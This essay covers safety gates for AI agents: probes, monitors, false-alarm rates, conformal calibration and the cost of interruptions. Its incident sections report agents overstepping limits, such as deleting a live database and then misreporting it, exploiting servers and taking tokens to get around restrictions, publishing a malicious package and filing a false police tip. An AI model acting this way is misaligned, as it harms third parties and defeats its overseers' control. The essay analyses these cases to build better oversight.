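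| Risk | Equivalent loss | Execute if confidence exceeds | Model's own probability | Internal method | Internal method, new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5.56 | 10% | 0.351 | 0.356 | 0.349 |
| Medium | $10 | 50% | 0.015 | 0.100 | 0.011 |
| High | $50 | 90% | −0.323 | 0.024 | −0.016 |

At low risk, all the methods do about equally well, because executing almost everything is close to the best policy. At high risk, relying on the model's own probability is much worse than never calling a tool, which would score zero. Recalibrating that probability on past calls raises the score to exactly zero. The internal method scores just above zero, about the same as an agent that executed 11 correct calls and one wrong one out of 100. The scores at low risk imply that the model got roughly 42% of its calls right, so perfect confidence estimates would have scored about 0.42. The two other Llama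 models scored 0.023 and 0.013 at high risk.

This "high" risk corresponds to a loss of only $50. A $20,000 payment would require 99.975% confidence, far beyond anything the experiment tested. The experiment also used harmless tools, such as weather forecasts, so the risk existed only in the scoring.

The last column of the table is the most worrying for an unfamiliarity gate. For this column, Subramani and colleagues left each of the 50 tools out of the training data in turn and tested the method on the omitted tool. The method did no better overall than a recalibrated version of the model's own probability, and at high risk it scored below zero in all three models. The confidence score was therefore least useful on tools missing from the training data, where an office would most want a warning.

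### Lists of dangerous tools

The deferral rule needs estimates of both p and L, and a familiarity score doesn't measure L. For payments, the software can read the amount from the call. For other actions, the simplest approach is a fixed list of tools that always need approval, such as those that make transfers or delete customer records. A list needs no training data and reliably catches every call to a listed tool.

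A list of tools that need approval works badly for general-purpose tools. In an example from Subramani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to remove a file called slash.txt, and the agent responds with `rm -rf /`, a command that wipes the user's files. The same command-line tool can also list a folder's contents, so requiring approval for every use would interrupt a lot of harmless work. A web browser has the same problem, because an agent can use it to read a page or to buy a car.

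A classifier can instead judge what the agent is trying to do with the tool. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It works like the gate described here, but responds to certain kinds of behaviour rather than to unfamiliarity.

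### A probe for high stakes

A probe might also detect high stakes directly. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trained one on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice.

Their training data was synthetic. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes requests, it relied too much on words that gave away the stakes. They therefore had it invent situations first, then write requests for each in various tones, lengths and languages. They discarded requests that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous and those that a classifier could sort from words such as "minor" or "trivial" alone.

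A probe that read only the last token did poorly. The stakes often depend on the whole conversation, so the better probes combined scores from every token. The researchers chose a version that learns how much weight to give each token. On conversations from outside datasets, including medical records and tool use, it had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the portions used for development. On the separate test portions, it performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that the team had prompted or trained for the job, while using roughly a millionth of the compute.

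Like the other monitors tested, the probe makes too many mistakes to use alone. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using it as a first filter because it takes little computing. The probe scores every conversation, the cases with the least certain scores go to a larger model, and the system averages the two scores. For the same amount of computing, this combination worked better than either method alone. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run also improved it noticeably.

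The results would probably be worse for an office agent, for two reasons. First, the researchers removed ambiguous cases from the test data as well, and balanced it so that half of the remaining conversations were high-stakes. Most office work includes ambiguous cases and isn't evenly split between high and low stakes. Second, the labels describe whole conversations, while a gate has to judge single actions. An agent can look up a clinic's opening hours during a conversation about cancer, or delete a shared folder during one about tidying up.

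A reasonable arrangement would keep the most dangerous tools on a fixed list and use the stakes probe for browsers and command lines, where lists fail. An unfamiliarity score would then determine which moderate-stakes actions to review.

### A deleted database

Two incidents help test whether unfamiliarity would have been the right trigger. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. He wrote publicly that the agent had deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when it had been told to change nothing. The agent also incorrectly told him that the data could not be recovered.

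It isn't clear that anything in this situation was unfamiliar. Coding agents often change databases, and "don't change anything" is an ordinary instruction. The agent wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. If it did, a novelty score based on earlier runs might have risen at that point. But this is an inference, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence and there are no public activations from the run.

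A list of actions that always require approval would have been enough, since deleting a live database is an obvious candidate for it whatever the agent's activations look like. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That reduces L, because an agent that deletes a development copy does little harm.

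### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the other incident. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On July 18, 2026, the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through the page's form.

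Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty. The police site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

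According to Bot Mutiny, the model's instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions, among other actions, but not submitting forms. This is a typical failure of fixed lists, because someone has to think of each dangerous action in advance, and an ordinary web form can be used for anything from signing up for a newsletter to reporting a crime.

An unfamiliarity gate might not have done better. The model probably didn't know the victim or the street, but it wouldn't know most of the names on randomly selected pages either, so a gate based on names would have stopped nearly every task. A novelty score would have worked only if a homicide page stood out from a reference set of random pages, which is very varied. The published accounts mention no analysis of activations for this case, so these are also inferences.

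The high stakes were much easier to see. A stakes probe should recognise a page about a killing, a police form and an invented witness statement, although nobody has reported running one on this case. In Anthropic's interpretation, quoted by Bot Mutiny, the model seems only to have been producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If that is right, the model was completing a routine exercise, which may have seemed no different from the last one until the form went to real police.

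Most of the other cases in the report involve an obstacle. In one, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for this pattern, in which the model can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

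A novelty score might well have been high when an agent doing scientific analysis began running commands on someone else's server, but a simpler trigger is available. If a system has just refused the agent access, software can hold any attempt to reach the same resource by another route. This check needs only the log of tool calls, and it would also work on an agent that gets around restrictions so often that doing so looks normal.

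### When unfamiliar details made a model less careful

In some earlier incidents, the model came across unfamiliar details and drew the wrong conclusion from them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, all from cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it enabled.

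In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen outside systems installed it. According to The Decoder, the model had correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. It concluded this partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that certified the identity of the websites it visited, and partly because the date was in 2026.

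Both details would have been reasons for a gate to stop the action, but the model treated them as reasons to continue. This supports placing the gate outside the model, where the model's interpretation can't overrule it. It also shows that such details are weak evidence of danger, because today's date will be unfamiliar on every job to any model that still expects the year of its training data.

This is the only case here in which researchers examined activations. They found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. This evidence concerns whether the model believed what it wrote, so it is still an inference that a familiarity signal would have triggered. Anthropic also reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely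 to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. A gate that only prompted this model to reconsider would probably have achieved little.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The target's name had been in the prompt from the start, so a check for unfamiliar names would have had little to detect. The incident resembles the payment to a well-known supplier with a fraudster's account number. Comparing the company's web address with a list of permitted targets would have caught the error, but none of the prompts said which systems were in scope.

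Anthropic tested whether its current safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that screen for cyberattacks would have blocked all three, and those that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated also misled the monitor.

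## How many false alarms would a gate raise?

When mistakes are rare, most of a gate's alarms are false, even if its detector ranks actions well. Suppose an office's agents take 10,000 guarded actions in a year and 20 of them are mistakes. A gate with a detection rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would stop about 13 of the 20 mistakes and let about seven through. It would also stop 499 of the 9,980 good actions, so about one alarm in 40 would be real.

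If π is the share of actions that are mistakes, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

real alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × d/f.

Here the first factor is 1/499 and the second is 12.8. Even perfect detection would only raise the share of alarms that are real to one in 26, so reducing false alarms matters more than improving detection. For half the alarms to be real at 64% detection, f would have to fall to about 0.13%, or one false alarm per 780 good actions.

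The gate may still be worthwhile even though only one alarm in 40 is real. If a review costs $5, the 512 alarms cost about $2,560, or $200 for each mistake caught. By the deferral rule, the gate is then worthwhile when a mistake costs more than $200. But this assumes that the clerk checks the 500th alarm as carefully as the first.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its users for permission before running most commands. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one of these requests was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a clerk would, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such requests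 with an automatic check. But if a clerk's attention faded in the same way, the clerk would approve the action in most of the 13 real alarms.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automatic check, which reads text rather than activations. A language model first gives a quick yes or no on each action, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about that action before making a final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls, the false-alarm rate was 8.5% for the quick stage alone and 0.4% for the two stages together. The table applies the published rates to the office's 20 mistakes in 10,000 actions.

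| Gate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% detection, 5% false alarms | 13 | 499 | 2.5% |
| Claude Code, quick stage only | 19 | 848 | 2.2% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 17 | 40 | 29% |

A familiarity score could replace the quick first stage, with a ledger check or a language model as the second. The detection rates are uncertain because they come from only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The original two stages missed 17% of these, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

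Claude Code also makes each false alarm less disruptive. The agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the job. A person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

### Alarms over a whole task

The 5% rate is for a single check, but a gate may check every step of a task. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance that a harmless task passes all n is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

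1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-step task, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.5%. Even Claude Code's false-alarm rate of 0.4% would interrupt a third of sessions if each session had 100 such checks.

Steps of one task are rarely independent. If a supplier's name looks unfamiliar at step two, it probably still looks unfamiliar at step three. If each of n steps has a chance p of a false alarm, and the steps aren't independent, the chance of at least one false alarm can be anywhere from p to np (capped at 1). It equals p if the alarms always occur together, and np if no two ever occur in the same task.

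Correlation between steps doesn't change the average number of false alarms. Over 100 harmless tasks of ten steps each, a 5% rate produces about 50. If the steps are independent, these alarms interrupt about 40 tasks, mostly once each. If all the steps in a task always raise alarms together, they interrupt about five tasks, ten times each. Correlation therefore helps most if the clerk's approval covers the rest of the task, because one odd supplier then leads to one question rather than ten.

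An office can avoid guessing the correlation by using whole tasks to set its threshold. It takes the highest score from each past harmless task and chooses a threshold that only 5% of those scores exceed. Lin and colleagues warn that improving the calibration of single steps doesn't guarantee calibration over a whole run.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a monitor on whole sequences in this way. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as any step of a model's answer looks too unsafe. On step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, it kept false alarms within the chosen limit, but the share of wrong solutions it caught depended on the score it used. With the false-alarm limit at around 30%, a monitor using a separate model trained to check each step caught over 90% of a small Mistral model's wrong solutions, while one using Mistral's own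 token probabilities caught about half.

*E-valuator* (2025) also controls false alarms over a whole run, but it accumulates evidence from the scores at each step. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the single threshold raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution.

### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. An office that tolerates false-alarm rates up to 5% uses only the part of the curve between 0% and 5%, which contributes at most 0.05 to the area.

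A detector that catches no mistakes until its false-alarm rate reaches 5%, and all of them above that, has an AUROC of 0.95 but would be useless to this office. A detector that scores 60% of the mistakes above everything else and ranks the rest at random has an AUROC of only 0.80, yet it catches 60% of the mistakes with no false alarms.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, looked for this problem in monitors that read activations. None of them measures unfamiliarity, so the results show what can happen to a probe-based gate rather than how a familiarity score would do. The audit covers four tasks:

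- recognising high-stakes inputs, using the data from McKenzie and colleagues
- predicting whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before it writes anything
- predicting whether a Qwen agent in AgentDojo, the office-style benchmark, will obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output
- predicting whether an agent will fail a task in customer-management software, using a benchmark called ST-WebAgentBench

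For each task, Gao set thresholds on separate calibration data, aiming for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within a limit of 5% or 10%. The table shows the results on the test data. The combined monitors use both activations and the visible text.

| Monitor | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | False alarms, 5% budget | Detection, 10% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
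| High stakes, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusal, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Hidden instruction, combined | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Hidden instruction, average activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Failed web task, combined | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

With its threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of harmless inputs, the high-stakes monitor missed over a third of its targets, despite an AUROC of 0.957. Its actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, which would have given the office in the opening example about 66 false alarms instead of 499. But the published rates imply that the 0.7% comes from two false alarms among roughly 300 harmless inputs.

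Reading activations did help on the first two tasks. At the 5% setting, the combined monitor detected 64% of high-stakes inputs, compared with 38% for a monitor that used only the text. For refusals, the combined monitor detected 72% and the text-only monitor 61%.

The hidden-instruction results are much worse. The monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. This is partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the agent attempted each case up to ten times. The threshold had to allow for the highest score among all the harmless attempts at a case, so it was much stricter than a threshold for single attempts would have been.

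At the 10% setting, the monitor reading the last token's activation raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the combined monitor on 15 (20.0%). Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been under 0.2%. So the test cases were probably different from the calibration cases, even though only the user tasks were new and the agent, benchmark and kind of attack were the same. The text-only monitor also reached 20%, so the problem wasn't limited to monitors that read activations.

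Gao repeated the analysis using only one attempt per case. With a new threshold for the 10% budget, the combined monitor detected 64% of unsafe cases and raised false alarms on 12% of harmless ones. That false-alarm rate is closer to the budget, but the sample had only 14 unsafe and 34 harmless cases. An office whose agent retries failed jobs can't assume that a threshold tested on single attempts will perform the same way.

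In one experiment, training a refusal monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% setting, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, so someone choosing by AUROC would have picked the monitor that did worse at that setting. Gao treats this as exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

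Gao acknowledges that the audit is small. The plan required at least 40 unsafe cases for the hidden-instruction test, but it had only 38, so Gao labels the test's support insufficient. Zero detections out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the hidden-instruction test used one kind of attack. The four tasks aren't a random sample, so we can't infer from the audit how often activation monitors fail.

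### Why a threshold needs 59 harmless cases

The web-task monitor has no detection rates because Gao had too few harmless cases to set a threshold. The number of harmless cases needed doesn't depend on the detector.

Suppose an office has scores for m harmless cases and wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of future harmless cases will raise an alarm. To keep false alarms as rare as its data allow, it sets the threshold at the highest of the m scores. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m scores fall below t. Each does so with probability 0.95, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ. Keeping that chance to at most 5% requires m to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so the office needs at least 59 harmless cases. This is the same calculation as for the error-free payment trials.

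The office therefore needs 59 cases. It would need 29 for a 10% budget, and the web-task monitor had only 23. It would need 299 for a 1% budget, and about 2,300 for the 0.13% rate at which half the alarms in the opening example would be real.

With few calibration cases, this method can raise fewer false alarms than its setting allows. If the threshold is the highest of m calibration scores, a new harmless case exceeds it with probability 1/(m + 1) on average. The high-stakes monitor had 69 calibration cases, so its expected false-alarm rate at the 5% setting was about 1.4%, which helps explain why the test produced so few alarms.

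The cases must also be independent. Ten attempts at one task count as one case, and 500 payments to the same 40 suppliers may count as little more than 40 cases if the score depends mainly on the supplier. The bound also doesn't show how many mistakes the gate would catch. The office can set a threshold with 59 harmless cases, but every future mistake might score below it.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

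Conformal calibration methods turn any score into a decision with a known average error rate. They need fewer cases than Gao's bound because their guarantee is weaker.

The version in Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, suits a novelty gate. Suppose an office has novelty scores for n ordinary payments, and a new payment has score s. Its conformal p-value is

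u = (1 + number of past payments scoring at least s) / (n + 1).

For a 5% false-alarm rate, the gate stops the payment if u is at most 0.05. If three of 99 past payments score at least as high as the new one, u is 4/100, so the gate stops it.

This rule works because a new payment from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This holds for any model and any score, even random noise. But a gate that used noise would also stop only 5% of the frauds. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) makes the same point about conformal methods in general, that the guarantee holds however bad the score is, but the result is useless if the score is bad.

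The 5% is also an average over all the sets of past payments an office might have collected. With only 19 payments, the gate can stop anything that scores above all of them, and the average false-alarm rate is 1/20. But if many offices did this, about 38% of them (0.95¹⁹) would have a rate above 5% until they recalibrated. With Gao's 59 cases, that share falls to 5%. Bates and colleagues developed p-values with this stronger kind of guarantee because an average over possible data sets doesn't protect a company with an unlucky one.

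Mistakes are rare, so most payments with low p-values will be fine. A p-value of 0.04 doesn't mean that a payment is 96% likely to be a mistake. Bates and colleagues show that a standard procedure can limit the average share of ordinary cases among those flagged. But it compares a whole batch of p-values at once, which suits a nightly review better than a gate that must decide on one payment at a time. It also counts every unusual payment as a correct alarm, even if nothing is wrong with it.

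### A robot that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, the best-known system that uses conformal calibration to make a machine ask for help. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

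A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the researchers collected 400 example situations and labelled the right option in each. To succeed in 85% of situations, the system sets a cut-off that the right option's probability reached in at least 85% of the examples, with a small correction for sample size. In a new situation, it keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. The robot acts if one option remains and asks the person to choose if several do.

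Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot asks. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot uses the plastic bowl.

For tasks with several steps, the researchers scored the whole task by the lowest probability of the right option at any step. This is the same remedy as calibrating a gate on whole tasks, and it works even though the steps depend on each other.

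The robot succeeded about as often as its targets required, but it asked a lot of questions. When it sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, it succeeded in 74% of trials, against a target of 75%, and asked for help in 92%. Without help, it succeeded in 38%. A worse score didn't break the guarantee, but it made the robot ask more often. In a simulated version of the kitchen task, replacing the original language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured some option letters over others, raised the share of trials with a question from 67% to 86%, while the success rate of the robot's plans stayed at 87%.

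The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which seems unlikely in long sessions, given the study of Claude Code's testers. KnowNo responds to ambiguity rather than unfamiliarity, so, like semantic entropy, it would probably miss a forged invoice.

### A harm budget for a phone agent

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. This method is closer to an activation gate because it computes a risk score from the last hidden state of a model given the screen, the user's goal and the proposed action. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned this model on steps labelled harmful or harmless, so the score measures learned risk rather than unfamiliarity. If the score is too high, a second model decides whether the agent should stop, reconsider or ask the user.

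Instead of limiting false alarms, CORA limits harm. The user picks a budget α, and the system chooses the highest threshold τ for which

(number of harmful calibration steps scoring at most τ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The budget covers harmful actions that the gate lets through. With a budget of 5%, these made up 2.42% of 1,075 held-out steps, and the system sent about 10% of steps to the second model.

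Such a budget has to suit the base rate. In the office with 20 mistakes in 10,000 actions, only 0.2% of actions are harmful, so an agent with no gate would meet a 5% budget. To halve the harm, the office would need a budget of 0.1%, and because of the +1 in the formula, it would need at least 999 calibration actions to set one that low.

The rule also picks the most permissive threshold that fits the budget, which may not be the most sensible one. Lowering the threshold from the calibrated 0.952 to a fixed 0.5 cut harmful actions from 2.42% to 0.56% of steps, while the share sent to the second model rose only from 10% to 14%. That is a good trade if mistakes would do serious harm.

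False-alarm rates varied widely between tests. On 150 harmless phone tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, the system flagged 0.42% of steps. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, the system had a false-alarm rate of 53.9% and detected 76.5% of the risky cases.

An average error rate can also hide the failures that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose tool calls an attacker can influence through emails or webpages. In its tests, about 12% of the fields in tool calls specified a target, such as a recipient or a payment account. An agent could therefore meet a 1% error budget averaged over all fields and still get up to about 8% of those targets wrong. In one test with a 10% budget, the overall error rate was 2.9%, but the system let through every target field that the attacker had changed.

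They solve this by giving each kind of field its own threshold and budget. This requires enough examples of each kind, but fields for passwords and other credentials were so rare that the lowest budget the data could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. For an invoice, the account number would get a stricter budget than the payment reference, if the office had enough past cases to calibrate it.

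### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees require new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. An unfamiliarity gate is meant to catch cases that break this condition.

If the company opens a branch in Portugal, its first hundred genuine Portuguese invoices might all raise alarms. That wouldn't violate the 5% guarantee, which covers only payments that resemble past ones. The calibrated rate is therefore a poor forecast of the workload when the business is changing.

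With a harm budget, the danger is instead that the system will miss real harm. A new kind of fraud might get a low risk score, and the calibration set would contain no examples of it that could be used to catch the error. The system would let the payment through while still appearing, from its past results, to be within budget.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) measured how much a guarantee weakens when someone else controls what the model reads. The study calibrated language models that answered questions alone, so that the set of plausible answers included the right one 90% of the time. When the models answered after reading only wrong answers from other agents, the rate fell to 74%. On low-confidence questions, it fell from 87% to 47%, while the overall average an operator would monitor stayed at 76%. A forger has the same kind of influence over an office agent, because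 the agent has to read the invoice.

Feng and colleagues suggest correcting for change by reweighting the calibration cases. If an app is twice as common in use as it was in the calibration data, each of its cases counts double. This helps when the mix of familiar cases shifts, but it can't help with an app that is missing from the calibration data or with the first invoice from Portugal, because there are no cases to reweight.

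## Does stopping the agent improve the outcome?

Stopping an agent can lower its success rate even when most alarms are right, because an interruption can cause a task that was going well to fail. Whether a gate helps depends on what happens after the alarm and, if a person makes the decision, on how carefully that person reviews the action.

### An accurate critic that did damage

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic to predict at each step whether an agent would fail its task. The critic reads the text of the agent's run, not its activations. It had an AUROC of 0.936 on new tasks.

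When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software intervened, up to three times per task. In one version, it undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the other, it let the action stand and sent the agent a message predicting failure and asking it to reconsider. The researchers tested each version with and without recalibrating the critic's probabilities. The table shows success rates without the critic and with the best of these four variants.

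| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, the critic lowered MiniMax's performance by about 26 points and left GLM's unchanged. Its clearest success was a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where Qwen fails about 94% of the time.

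The critic did all its damage on tasks that the agent would have got right within its first step or two. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately and correctly identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, so the agent started searching. This triggered the critic again, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax failed to give any answer on 3.3% of HotPotQA questions without the critic and 46.1% with it.

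In a quiz, leaving a question blank is as bad as answering it wrong. Withholding a payment is usually less harmful than making a wrong one, since someone can pay a late invoice tomorrow. So the 26-point drop probably overstates the harm that a payment gate would do.

A better detector wouldn't have helped much. Even if the software had intervened only on runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 points. In one test, Qwen succeeded 49% of the time when interrupted at random and 51% when the critic interrupted it equally often. The problem is mostly how the agents react to being interrupted, so a gate that reads activations would have it too.

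### The break-even condition

Let p be the share of tasks that fail without a gate, r the share of those failures that the gate turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In other words, the gate has to repair more failures than it causes.

For a gate, r is the detection rate times the share of detected failures that the deferral repairs, and d is the false-alarm rate times the share of falsely flagged jobs that fail because of the interruption. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and would fail 10% of them without the gate. The gate detects 80 of the 100 failures, and the deferral repairs 30% of those, or 24. It also raises false alarms on 10% of the 900 jobs that would have succeeded, or 90, and half of these then fail. The agent gains 24 successes and loses 45, so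 its success rate falls from 90% to 87.9%.

Perfect detection alone would not prevent a loss, because the gate would still disrupt 45 jobs and repair only 30. For the gate to break even, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 5.3%, or the agent would have to lose only about 27% of the good jobs that the gate interrupted.

This calculation counts every failure equally, which is wrong for payments. Suppose all 100 failures are payments to the wrong account, and any job that goes badly after an interruption ends with no payment at all. The gate then prevents 80 wrong payments, including 56 in jobs that still fail after the interruption. But 101 invoices stay unpaid until someone deals with them, because the agent would have paid another 45 correctly if it hadn't been interrupted. If a wrong payment costs 20 times as much as an unpaid invoice, preventing 80 wrong payments saves as much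 as 1,600 unpaid invoices would cost, and the gate leaves only 101 unpaid. The office is much better off, even though the success rate still falls by 2.1 points.

The result depends on interrupted jobs ending safely. If the agent instead kept trying until some payment went through, those 101 invoices could also be paid wrongly. With the 20 failures the gate missed, that would make 121 wrong payments, which is worse than having no gate. A gate on payments should therefore hold the transfer until a record or a person clears it.

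### Testing a gate on 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention before deploying it. In their pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen failed about 89% of the tasks. The intervention turned about 12% of the failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures, so it would help only if the failure rate was above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. They therefore expected it to help, and it did on the full set of 202 tasks.

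The 56% is a rough figure, because a failure rate of 89% leaves only five or six successes in 50 tasks. An office would have too few failures instead. If 20 of its 10,000 actions are mistakes, a pilot of 50 actions will probably contain no mistakes. The office could use the pilot to see how many good jobs the gate spoils, but it would have to replay known mistakes in a test system to estimate the repair rate.

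An agent's results also vary from run to run. Choosing the better of two runs would have raised Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%, so on about 11 tasks in 100, a second run succeeds where the first failed, even without a critic. In one comparison over 100 tasks, Vasudev and colleagues counted 7 repairs and 11 disruptions for Qwen, about what chance alone would produce. A pilot should therefore run each task at least twice without the gate to measure this variation.

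The success rates in this study are more trustworthy than its estimates of r and d. The published totals for MiniMax across HotPotQA and GAIA are 61 repairs and 62 disruptions. These totals would leave its success rate almost unchanged, which is inconsistent with the drops of 26 and 30 points.

### What the agent could do instead

The interventions in this study gave the agent no new information, but when they worked, it was often because the agent then found some itself. For example, on a question about which show a television host was best known for, Qwen first guessed *Saturday Night Live*, but after three interruptions it looked up the host and correctly answered *The Late Late Show*. A deferral suited to the kind of unfamiliarity that triggered the gate could send the agent straight to the missing information.

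| Deferral | Main cost | What it can repair | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the missing fact | Seconds of computing | A gap that a trusted record fills | An unknown name |
| Ask a clarifying question | A short interruption and a wait | A vague or incomplete instruction | An ambiguous request |
| Do a dry run | Building and maintaining a test copy | Errors that show up in the result | A familiar task the agent may get wrong |
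| Take a reversible step | Delay and some clearing up | Mistakes that someone notices in time | An outcome nobody can predict |
| Hand over to a person | The most staff time | Whatever the person can find out | An unusual combination of ordinary details |

A lookup has to use a source that a forger doesn't control. Calling the phone number printed on the Tarn Hollow invoice would only reach the forger, who would say the invoice is real.

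Stopping the agent to ask a question helps when the person it asks knows the answer. Anthropic describes a case in which a user told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Asking "which job?" would have resolved the ambiguity. But if the agent asks the manager whether to pay Tarn Hollow, and the forged invoice has fooled the manager too, the manager will approve the payment.

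In a dry run, the agent makes the payment in a copy of the ledger first. This would reveal a duplicate payment or a wrong currency, but not that the account belongs to a fraudster.

Many actions have a reversible version. The agent can archive a folder instead of deleting it, or save a payment as a draft. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages among irreversible actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible, though a model made these judgements without seeing everything that customers' systems did with the calls.

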